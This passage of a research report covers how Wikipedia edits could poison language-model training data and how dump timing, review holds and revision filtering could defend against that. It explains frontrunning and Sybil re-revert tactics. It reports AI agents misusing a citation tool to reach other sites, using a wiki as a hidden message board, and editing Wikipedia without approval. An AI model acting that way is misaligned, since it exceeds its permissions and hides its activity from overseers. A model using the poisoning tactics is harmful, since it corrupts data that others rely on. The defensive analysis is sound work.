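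DFRLab writes that training data "has already been compromised". This claim fits the RT article better than the Pravda network, because the audit shows only that a crawler copied the network's pages. The network is large enough to matter. Alber and colleagues shifted a small model's output on vaccines with 2,000 fake articles, a small fraction of 40,000. However, those articles were all about one subject, while Pravda's cover many, and the audit did not measure how many would pass a developer's filters.

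In March 2025, DFRLab and the Finnish company CheckFirst reported nearly 2,000 links to the Pravda network's sites in Wikipedia articles across 44 languages. The links alone don't show whether propagandists added them or ordinary editors mistook the sites for news. Either way, a sentence based on such a source enters the Wikipedia dump with the rest of the article, and it remains even if a corpus builder later strips out the footnotes. A quality filter trained on pages that Wikipedia cites, like the one Meta built for LLaMA, could also treat a cited Pravda page as an example of good text. Nobody appears to have traced one of these citations into a trained model.

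### OpenAI's agents on open wikis

The Pravda network relies on volume. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by operating websites and other software, could bring similar volume to wikis. On 5 October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation reported activity on its sites by agents it believed OpenAI had run.

Greig (2026) reports in *Wikimedia Foundation* that the agents' wiki edits were not published. In a slightly narrower statement, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026), the foundation says that the edits "were not published to pages with visibility to general readers" and that almost all were tests in sandboxes, areas set aside for practice. A few changed the settings of a citation tool, which the foundation thinks was an attempt to use the tool to fetch data from other websites. Nobody had sought the community approval that Wikipedia requires for bots.

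The foundation also described failed attempts to misuse Etherpad, a note-taking tool it hosts, in the same way. *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms* (Muncaster, 2026) adds that the agents' hundreds of thousands of queries to Wikidata may have contributed to a partial outage in May. The foundation found no sign that anyone had compromised its systems or data.

The agents seem to have been looking for ways to reach other websites, which is not training-data poisoning. Someone building a corpus of encyclopedia articles would also have no use for practice pages. However, the foundation warned that agents might in future "make misleading edits at scale", which volunteers would have to find and undo.

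An incident on another wiki suggests how large that scale could be. OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a German-language programming wiki that anyone can edit, as a private message board for about two months, according to Fortune (2026). SiliconANGLE reports that researchers found roughly 17,000 posts there under more than 3,700 names. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade.

That is about 280 posts a day. English Wikipedia receives more edits than that every three minutes, so the volume alone might not attract attention there, but the edits' origin might. About 98.5% of the DseWiki edits came from Microsoft cloud addresses, and Wikipedia's administrators often block the addresses of hosting companies. Neglected wikis with no active editors are more exposed. The agents on DseWiki were writing to each other, not to future models, but someone could use similar agents to publish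 false articles, and the Common Pile includes text from about 330,000 independent wikis.

404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes an agent that added text to live Wikipedia articles until editors noticed and banned it. The agent then complained on a blog. In one post, it named articles on Constitutional AI and scalable oversight, both AI safety topics, and insisted that the edits had cited verifiable sources. The case shows that editors can catch such an agent, but not how many they have missed.

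### The script that spread through a staff account

Seven months before the foundation's report on agents, one of its own accounts set off thousands of unwanted changes. On 5 March 2026, staff were reviewing user scripts, the small programs that editors write to customise the site. Wikipedia's software runs a user's scripts in their browser whenever they load a page. A staff member had loaded large numbers of other people's scripts into a staff account on Meta-Wiki, where volunteers coordinate work across Wikimedia's sites, and one of those scripts was malicious.

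In the Wikimedia Phabricator thread *The wikis are currently read-only*, volunteers traced the history of a vandalism script. Vandals had used it in 2023 against two other Russian-language wikis, and in 2024 a user placed a copy on the Russian Wikipedia, where it went unused for about a year and a half. When a staff account ran the script, it copied itself into the script pages of other accounts, which then posted "closing the project" in Russian across Meta-Wiki.

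The worm changed about 3,996 pages and replaced the scripts of 85 accounts, according to a count by the technology site Bleeping Computer quoted in The Signpost. It was active for 23 minutes, according to a Wikimedia Foundation statement copied into the forum thread *Wikipedia hit by self-propagating JavaScript worm that vandalized pages* (2026). The foundation stopped all editing on its sites for about two hours and restored the affected pages. It also switched off user scripts for most of the day, then restored them with limits on loading material from other websites, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *User and site scripts are globally disabled* (2026).

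The script could do only what a logged-in user can do through the website. It could not reach the underlying database, so staff could undo the damage without restoring an old copy. It was dangerous because the staff account it used had powers comparable to those of administrators who can change the code that runs for every visitor. The English Wikipedia has only 15 such administrators.

Nobody was trying to influence a language model here either, and the foundation had set off the script by accident. But the number of pages it changed is close to the number of edits needed to get 250 poisoned documents into a dump, by the estimate of Carlini and colleagues. The script ran in a privileged account and made the changes in under half an hour, so rate limits on ordinary accounts would not stop an attacker who took over a privileged one.

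Such edits would still be hard to conceal, as staff noticed the thousands of identical messages almost at once. Even if every altered page had stayed that way for two hours, the chance of a monthly dump including any given one would have been only about 0.3%. An attacker with the same access would do better by making fewer changes, each worded differently, just before a dump.

### Has an edit changed a deployed model?

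There is no publicly confirmed case in which a particular Wikipedia edit changed a deployed model's answers by altering its weights during training. Stoner observed retrieval rather than training, Brazilek and colleagues trained small models themselves, and DFRLab's successful tests involved news and press releases rather than Wikipedia.

To confirm a case, a researcher would have to find the edit in the copy of Wikipedia that the developer used, and get the model to repeat the edit's claim with web search turned off. They would also have to rule out other sources, ideally by showing that a model trained on the same corpus without the edit doesn't repeat the claim. Leading developers don't disclose which copy they used, so an outsider usually can't check whether it contained the edit. The absence of a confirmed case is therefore weak evidence that none has happened.

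Researchers have a better chance of tracing an edit's effect in open models whose training data are public than in the commercial chatbots that people have aimed edits at. The copy of Wikipedia in Dolma, which OLMo 2 also used, should contain the long-lived hoax biography of the composer Jacob Isaacson. Because the false details are known, a researcher could search the rest of the corpus for other mentions of him, ask OLMo 2 about him, and train two small models, one with the article and one without, to see whether the article makes a difference. A model may well fail to retain a single obscure biography, however.

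## Delay, random order and stable revisions as defences

Frontrunning works because a dump preserves text that editors remove from Wikipedia soon afterwards. Wikimedia can therefore weaken the attack, even without catching vandalism faster, by making malicious edits have to survive longer to end up in the dump. Carlini and colleagues proposed that it either copy pages in random order over a longer period or hold the dump back and correct it before release. They described the attack and later the defences to researchers at Wikimedia, who acknowledged the weakness before the study came out.

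### Copying pages in random order

The old dump program went through pages in order of page number, so an attacker could work out when it would reach each one. If the program shuffled the pages, the attacker would know only when the job started and roughly when it would end. To be sure of getting an edit into the dump, the attacker would have to keep it live for the entire job.

Carlini and colleagues estimated the effect for the English Wikipedia. Suppose the program copies pages at an even pace over 24 hours, and an attacker edits many pages just as it starts. The team puts the average time that editors take to detect vandalism at 2.5 hours. If every edit lasts that long, only the pages that the program copies in the first 2.5 hours will contain malicious text. With a random order, these make up 2.5/24 of the edited pages, and the rest are safe:

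share protected = 1 − (time an edit lasts ÷ length of the job) = 1 − 2.5 ÷ 24 ≈ 0.896

The team gives this as 89.5%. The remaining 10.5% is higher than the 6.5% estimated for an attack on the existing dumps, but this doesn't show that shuffling the pages would help the attacker, because the two figures rest on different assumptions. The 6.5% is a lower bound that counts an edit only if it was early enough and lasted long enough in the worst case, while the 10.5% is a plain average.

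A fairer baseline is an attacker who can time an edit to within an hour. About 32% of the reverted edits in the study lasted at least an hour, so by this calculation random order would cut the success rate from about 32% to about 10%.

The real gain would probably be smaller, because the 2.5-hour average looks too low. In the same data, 10% of reverted edits lasted more than a day, so they would be live for all 24 hours of the job. These alone account for 2.4 hours of the average. Another 22% lasted between an hour and a day, which adds at least 0.2 hours. If that 22% lasted six hours on average, nearly 16% of the malicious edits would get into the dump.

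The estimate also assumes that nobody restores an edit after a revert. Carlini and colleagues warn that an attacker could do this automatically using false identities, known as Sybil accounts. Under random order, the attacker's chance depends on the total time the text is live during the job, so ten edits of 2.5 hours each would cover the whole day. On a page where editors revert within five minutes, the attacker would need nearly 300 edits, and an administrator would protect the page long before that. The tactic is more likely to work on a few neglected pages.

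Copying the pages over a longer period would further reduce the chance that a short-lived edit ends up in the dump. But the pages would then be less consistent with each other. If an editor moved a passage from one article to another during the copying, the dump could contain it twice or not at all.

A corpus builder can get a similar effect without Wikimedia's help, because the full-history files contain every revision and its date. For each page, the builder picks a random moment in the past month and takes the revision that was live then. An attacker can't time an edit to a moment the builder has not yet chosen. An edit that lasts 2.5 hours has about a 0.35% chance of ending up in the corpus, and the text is on average only two weeks older than it would otherwise be.

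### Holding the copy back

In the other defence, Wikimedia would copy each page as usual but wait before publishing the file. Before release, it would update the copy with the corrections that trusted editors had made to the live site during the wait.

Carlini and colleagues calculate that holding English Wikipedia edits for one day instead of five minutes would catch 90% of reverted edits rather than 50%, cutting the remaining vandalism by a factor of five. These percentages exclude falsehoods that nobody reverts. A two-day hold would have left 21 of Magnus's 36 false claims in the copy.

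The restriction to trusted editors is essential because, if anyone's changes during the wait counted, an attacker could add malicious text in the last minute or remove a good passage from the copy by reverting it on the live page.

A hold is also a stronger defence than random order against someone with many accounts. Once Wikimedia has copied the page, restoring the malicious text on the live site doesn't change the copy, and one revert by a trusted editor is enough to remove the text from the copy.

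Wikimedia would have to decide which accounts to trust. It could accept reverts from established bots and from accounts with several hundred edits, but a patient attacker can reach that number by making harmless edits. It would also need a rule for corrections that are not reverts. If a trusted editor restores an exact earlier version, the program can use that version. If the editor rewrites a paragraph instead, the page may also contain new text from strangers, which the program would have to separate out.

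### One page under each defence

Suppose an attacker wants the next dump to include a false depth for a small lake. The attacker edits the article shortly before the program is due to copy it if the order is fixed, or as the job starts if the order is random. The table shows the result for three different lengths of time before a trusted editor reverts the edit.

| Time until the revert | Fixed order, no hold | Random order over 24 hours | Fixed order, one-day hold |
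|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | In the dump only if the timing is accurate to 5 minutes | 0.35% chance | Not in the dump |
| 2.5 hours | Very likely in the dump | 10.4% chance | Not in the dump |
| 3 days | In the dump | In the dump | In the dump |

Using both defences together would add little, because edits that last more than a day can get past either one. A longer hold would stop the edit in the last row, and the only drawback would be less current data.

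### What Wikimedia did

Nothing in the Wikimedia Foundation's published plans indicates that it adopted either defence. The January 2026 decision on Wikimedia Phabricator includes no review period. It recommends the new files to users as "more stable", which refers to how reliably the system produces them, not to stable revisions.

For the redesign, Wikimedia Foundation's *Dumps 2.0 Phase I* set the goal of publishing the files "with at most a 2 day delay". This limits how late the files may be but sets no minimum time for review. The delay doesn't protect anyone, because a lag in processing holds up the revert as much as the vandalism and so doesn't change which of them is in the file.

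The new system does not appear to shuffle pages either, and its files still group them by page number. If each export reads one fixed version of the central store, page order no longer affects which edits get in, so shuffling would not help.

The system also does not apply later reverts to an earlier copy. Its regular checks only compare the store with the live database, so a vandalised revision passes if the store has copied it correctly. Wikimedia Foundation's *Tune Reconciliation mechanism to do historic runs (all revisions, all wikis)* extends these checks to the full history of every wiki. Plans on Wikimedia Phabricator also cover notices of changes to a revision's visibility, such as when an administrator hides it, but administrators generally leave ordinary vandalism visible in the page history.

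Part of the reason is the dumps' primary goal, which the Wikimedia Foundation describes as the "right to fork", the freedom to copy a whole wiki and continue it somewhere else. Anyone who does that needs an exact copy, including edits that nobody has checked. A vetted copy would serve AI developers better, and Wikimedia could publish one as a separate file.

The central store would make such a file easier to produce than it was in 2022. A job run on the 8th of the month could export each page as it stood on the 1st and apply the reverts made since then.

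### What a checksum proves

The new export includes one security measure, a list of SHA-256 checksums that the system writes when it finishes exporting a wiki, according to Wikimedia Foundation's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025). Anyone who downloads a file can recalculate its checksum and compare it with the list. Similar hashes protect image datasets against split-view poisoning.

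A checksum mismatch reveals a damaged download or a file that someone altered on a mirror site, if the checksums came from Wikimedia itself. The engineer in charge preferred SHA-256 to two older methods because it is "still cryptographically unbroken". The system writes the checksum list only after a successful run, so automated programs can also use it to confirm that an export is complete and identify which files belong to it.

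None of this shows whether the articles are true, because the test accepts a faithful copy of a poisoned file and rejects a copy with the falsehood removed.

Checksums could still help outside researchers after an attack. A developer could publish the checksums of the dump files it used without releasing the rest of its corpus. Researchers would then know which dump to search for a suspicious edit.

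### Choosing revisions that have lasted

A corpus builder can imitate a hold with the full-history files. The builder chooses a cut-off date at least *N* days before the dump and takes the revision of each page that was live on that date. If editors reverted that revision within the next *N* days, the builder uses the most recent earlier revision that they did not revert.

Much of the necessary data is already public. Wikimedia rebuilds its history dataset in full every month and labels reverting and reverted revisions. A free program in the Community Data Science Collective's *mediawiki_dump_tools* turns a history dump into a table with one row per revision, showing its date and whether editors reverted it.

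A simpler rule would take the newest revision that stayed live for *N* days without an edit, but it works poorly on busy pages. *Every Data Lake Has a Past*, by Esmailoghli, Purtzel and colleagues, reports about 10,000 changes to a single table in Wikipedia's list of social networking websites. If someone edits a page every day, no recent revision stays live for a week, so the rule would select a very old revision or none. A fixed cut-off date avoids this problem.

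The revert records posted by xcollazo give a rough idea of how long to wait. A one-week wait would have caught 62% of the reverted edits and a 30-day wait 70%. Either wait would be less effective against a careful hoaxer, whose edits may never appear in such records.

Nobody appears to have tested this method on a training corpus, and none of the open recipes discussed earlier reports using it. An old copy of Wikipedia is safer than a new one only if someone later checks which revisions survived. Olmo 3's copy was more than two years old when the model came out, but the developers did not apply the reverts that editors had made in the meantime.

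A delay makes the data less current, which matters a great deal for a search engine or a voice assistant. Wikimedia Enterprise lists "completeness and timeliness" as the two things its customers need from Wikimedia's data. Timeliness matters much less for pretraining, because the finished model will be months out of date anyway and a chatbot can look up recent events. A 30-day wait would have made little difference to Olmo 3.

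Delaying the inclusion of good new text does little harm. If a newcomer adds an accurate paragraph after the cut-off, it is missing from this corpus but can enter the next one. Text added before the cut-off is excluded only if editors reverted it or reverted a later revision that contained it.

### Comparing successive dumps

Full-history files are very large, so a builder may prefer to compare two ordinary dumps and keep only the sentences that appear in both. An attacker would then have to get the same sentence into both dumps. If each attempt had a 6.5% chance of success and the attempts were independent, both would succeed about 0.4% of the time. But a falsehood that stays up for the whole month between the dumps will be in both after a single attempt.

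Research on Wikipedia's tables gives this method some indirect support. Esmailoghli and colleagues examined 37 million changes to 2.8 million tables and found that about 7% were rollbacks to an earlier state. Rollbacks came unusually fast and were much more likely than other edits to be made by a different user. That pattern fits patrollers undoing bad edits. Comparing versions a month apart would filter out most such edits.

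The researchers also cite earlier work on relations between tables, such as every name in one column also appearing in another. Relations that held across many versions tended to be more meaningful than those seen in only one. Neither result shows that long-lasting statements are true, and neither study tested poisoned text.

The main drawback of keeping only text that appears in both dumps is that it discards legitimate updates. If a town gets a new mayor in mid-June, the 1 June dump has the old name and the 1 July dump has the new one, so the builder keeps neither. A better approach is to check a page's edit history when the dumps differ and keep the new name if no one reverted it. This adds work only for pages that changed.

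Comparing websites would be less reliable than comparing dumps, because many websites copy Wikipedia. Carlini and colleagues suggest that users of general web data could trust an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many sites. If the same rule were applied to encyclopedia text, a false sentence could pass because a hundred mirrors had republished it.

None of the open recipes compares dumps this way. They do compare documents to remove duplicates, but when Graf and colleagues applied that step to poisoned web pages, it did not change how many got through.

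### Using revisions that editors have reviewed

Some Wikipedia language editions already use FlaggedRevs, a software extension that records which revisions a trusted editor has checked. The German edition was the first to adopt it, in 2008. Edits by established users appear at once. An edit by a newcomer or someone without an account goes into a queue, and the public sees the last approved revision until a reviewer accepts or reverts the edit.

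Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022), in *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, studied 17 editions over the year before and the year after each one introduced the system, counting the reverted edits that had been visible to the public. For users without accounts, the number fell by 1.78 standard deviations, a measure of how much the monthly figures vary. They scaled each edition's figures by their variation over the same two years, so even a clean drop from one steady level to another would have measured only about 2. The drop was therefore very clear, although this measure does not show what percentage of bad edits the system hid.

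The researchers also found that when an edition switched the system on, reviewers had to check many past edits by untrusted users as well as new ones. They reverted a large number of the past edits, which suggests that a second review can find bad edits that ordinary patrolling missed.

Wikimedia's ordinary dumps contain the newest revision of each page, whether or not anyone has approved it. Vandalism awaiting review on German Wikipedia can therefore enter a dump even though the public never sees it on the page.

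A builder can avoid this by looking up each page's last approved revision in the approval records, which Wikimedia publishes as a separate database table, and taking that revision's text from the full-history file. Tran and colleagues used those records for their study, and the monthly dumps still include database tables, according to Wikimedia Phabricator.

MediaWiki, the software that runs Wikipedia, has an export script, *dumpBackup.php*, with an option to "dump stable versions of pages". A comment in the code marks that mode as "extension defined", so an extension such as FlaggedRevs has to determine which versions are stable. The Wikimedia Foundation lists no stable-version file on its downloads page.

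None of the open recipes reports using approved revisions. WikiText comes closest because it is built from Wikipedia's Good and Featured articles. But that rating applies to the article rather than a particular revision, so WikiText's copy could still include vandalism added after the review.

Approval is also a limited check, because reviewers look for vandalism and obvious mistakes and may well accept a plausible false date. The German edition automatically approves edits from accounts that have made 300 edits and written 30 edit comments, a threshold that a determined attacker could reach.

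The system is unlikely to spread to many more editions. *Challenges in Restructuring Community-based Moderation* (Tran et al., 2024) reports that editors of the German edition voted 905 to 362 to keep it, but editors elsewhere worried that it would drive newcomers away. The 2022 study found little support for that fear, though it did find some evidence that people without accounts made fewer edits. The Wikimedia Foundation nevertheless stopped new installations in 2017 because of technical problems and the staff time they required. The extension's documentation, quoted in the Wikimedia Foundation's *Creating tracking bug for ease of further future changes*, describes it as "clunky, complex and not recommended for production use". The English Wikipedia uses a similar system on only a few pages, so builders of English corpora have few approved revisions to choose from.

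### Scoring text by how long it has persisted

A page can contain both a paragraph that dozens of editors have left alone and a sentence added this morning. Choosing a revision means accepting or rejecting both. The computer scientists B. Thomas Adler and Luca de Alfaro developed a way to score them separately, which became a tool called WikiTrust.

In their system, authors gain reputation when later editors keep their text and lose reputation when editors quickly remove that text. A new word starts with a level of trust based on its author's reputation, and gains trust each time a reputable editor revises the page and leaves the word in place. In 2007, Adler and de Alfaro tested the reputation part on the full histories of the French and Italian Wikipedias. Edits by authors with low reputations were more likely than average to be poor and to be undone later.

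A corpus builder could use such scores to drop recent, untested sentences and keep the rest of the page. An attacker might respond by making harmless changes from several other accounts, to make the false sentence seem to have survived several reviews. But new accounts have little reputation, so their edits would add little trust to the sentence.

A plausible hoax on a rarely edited page is harder to filter out. The invented composer Jacob Isaacson had a Wikipedia biography for more than 17 years, so a score based on age alone would rank it among the safest text on the site. Counting later revisions by other people is better, because an article that nobody else edits gains no trust. The count can still mislead, because an editor who fixes a comma or adds a category may not have read the facts. Builders should at least exclude bot edits from the count.

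The stricter count also discards accurate articles on obscure subjects, because few people edit them. A builder could include such articles once instead of repeating them, which keeps the information but limits the harm if some of it is false.

WikiTrust is no longer in active use, and a builder would have to recalculate the scores. The Wikimedia Foundation declined a task to "generate new persistence data". None of the open recipes reports weighting Wikipedia text by persistence.

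### Predicting which edits editors will revert

A builder who wants recent text can estimate the risk of an edit instead of waiting to see whether it lasts. Wikimedia has offered such estimates for years. Tran et al. describe ORES, a machine-learning service that calculates the probability that a revision is damaging. Wikimedia's newer revert-risk models predict whether editors will revert a revision, and Automoderator, the anti-vandalism tool for smaller editions, uses one of them.

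Developers test these models on past edits by comparing their predictions with what editors did. No published study appears to have tested them as a filter for training data, and none of the open recipes reports using them.

Corpus builders could apply the models much more strictly than Wikipedia can. ClueBot NG misses much of the vandalism because it must leave nearly all good edits alone. If a builder wrongly rejects a good edit, the corpus merely contains the previous revision of that page. A builder could also skip every flagged edit without reading it, whereas patrollers have to read what a program flags.

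That strictness would mainly affect newcomers, whose edits tend to get higher risk scores. The builder could reduce the loss by combining the score with a wait, accepting low-risk edits at once and high-risk ones after they had survived for 30 days.

The models learn from editors' past decisions, so a hoax that nobody noticed counts as a good edit in their training data. They are therefore weakest against the modest, well-formatted falsehoods that editors also miss.

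Wikimedia Enterprise supplies paying customers with some of these signals alongside the text, including revert-risk scores, which it counts among its "credibility signals". It says its HTML dumps also include the date each article was last modified and a structure describing the revision. A builder could use the date to set aside articles changed in the past few days, but this would not catch an older hoax that nobody has noticed.

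There is little evidence that customers use the scores when they prepare training text. Wikimedia Enterprise published a worked example that converts articles into plain text for model training. It extracts fields such as the title, language and dates, but no risk score. It keeps the original record beside the text, so a developer could add a filter later.

### Limiting repetition

Developers can also limit the damage from false text that gets past every other check by training on it fewer times. In the most repetitive run for OLMo 2's 32-billion-parameter model, a limit of two passes would have reduced the number of times the model trained on a false sentence from about 5.6 to two.

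Some developers, including the Common Pile and Olmo 3 teams, already limit repetition, but for quality reasons. A limit of about five passes might do little harm to performance, since the larger models tested by Zhou and colleagues did best at roughly that level. A limit of one pass could make a model noticeably worse at subjects Wikipedia covers.

Experiments by Chang and colleagues suggest that a false claim would have less effect on a model that saw it fewer times, but nobody has tested a limit on exposures as a defence. A limit would do little against an attacker who altered hundreds of separate articles, because the model would need to see each one only once. It would also miss copies of the same sentence in mirrors, question-and-answer datasets and rewritten text. Rewriting the training text could not replace a limit, because about two-thirds of the planted claims survived rewriting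 in tests by Graf and colleagues.

A developer who plans four passes over Wikipedia could keep the useful repetition and reduce the harmful kind by using a dump from a different month for each pass. The model would still train four times on text that had not changed, but only once on a short-lived edit that got into a single dump. Preparing four dumps takes more work, and no published recipe describes it. Dumps from different months would also give the model some conflicting facts, such as two names for a city's current mayor, though web pages of different ages already do that.

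### Editions with few reviewers

Most of these methods depend on someone noticing a bad edit. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could get around their defences by choosing quiet articles or languages with few moderators. In an edition with few editors, a 30-day wait may produce no corrections, and a long survival time may mean only that nobody looked. FlaggedRevs would not solve this problem, because it needs people to review the pending edits. The test on 17 editions excluded Wikipedias with very little activity, so its results do not cover the smallest ones.

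A builder can get some help from outside the edition. A language-independent revert-risk model can flag suspicious editing patterns, though it can't check whether a sentence is true. The builder can also look for and remove translations of articles that administrators have deleted from the English Wikipedia as hoaxes. Before accepting the edition, the builder could pay fluent speakers to check a random sample of articles, which might have caught the invented Scots in the Scots Wikipedia.

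Limiting repetition hurts models most in these languages, because a model that trains less often on the Icelandic Wikipedia, for example, may have little other Icelandic text to learn from.
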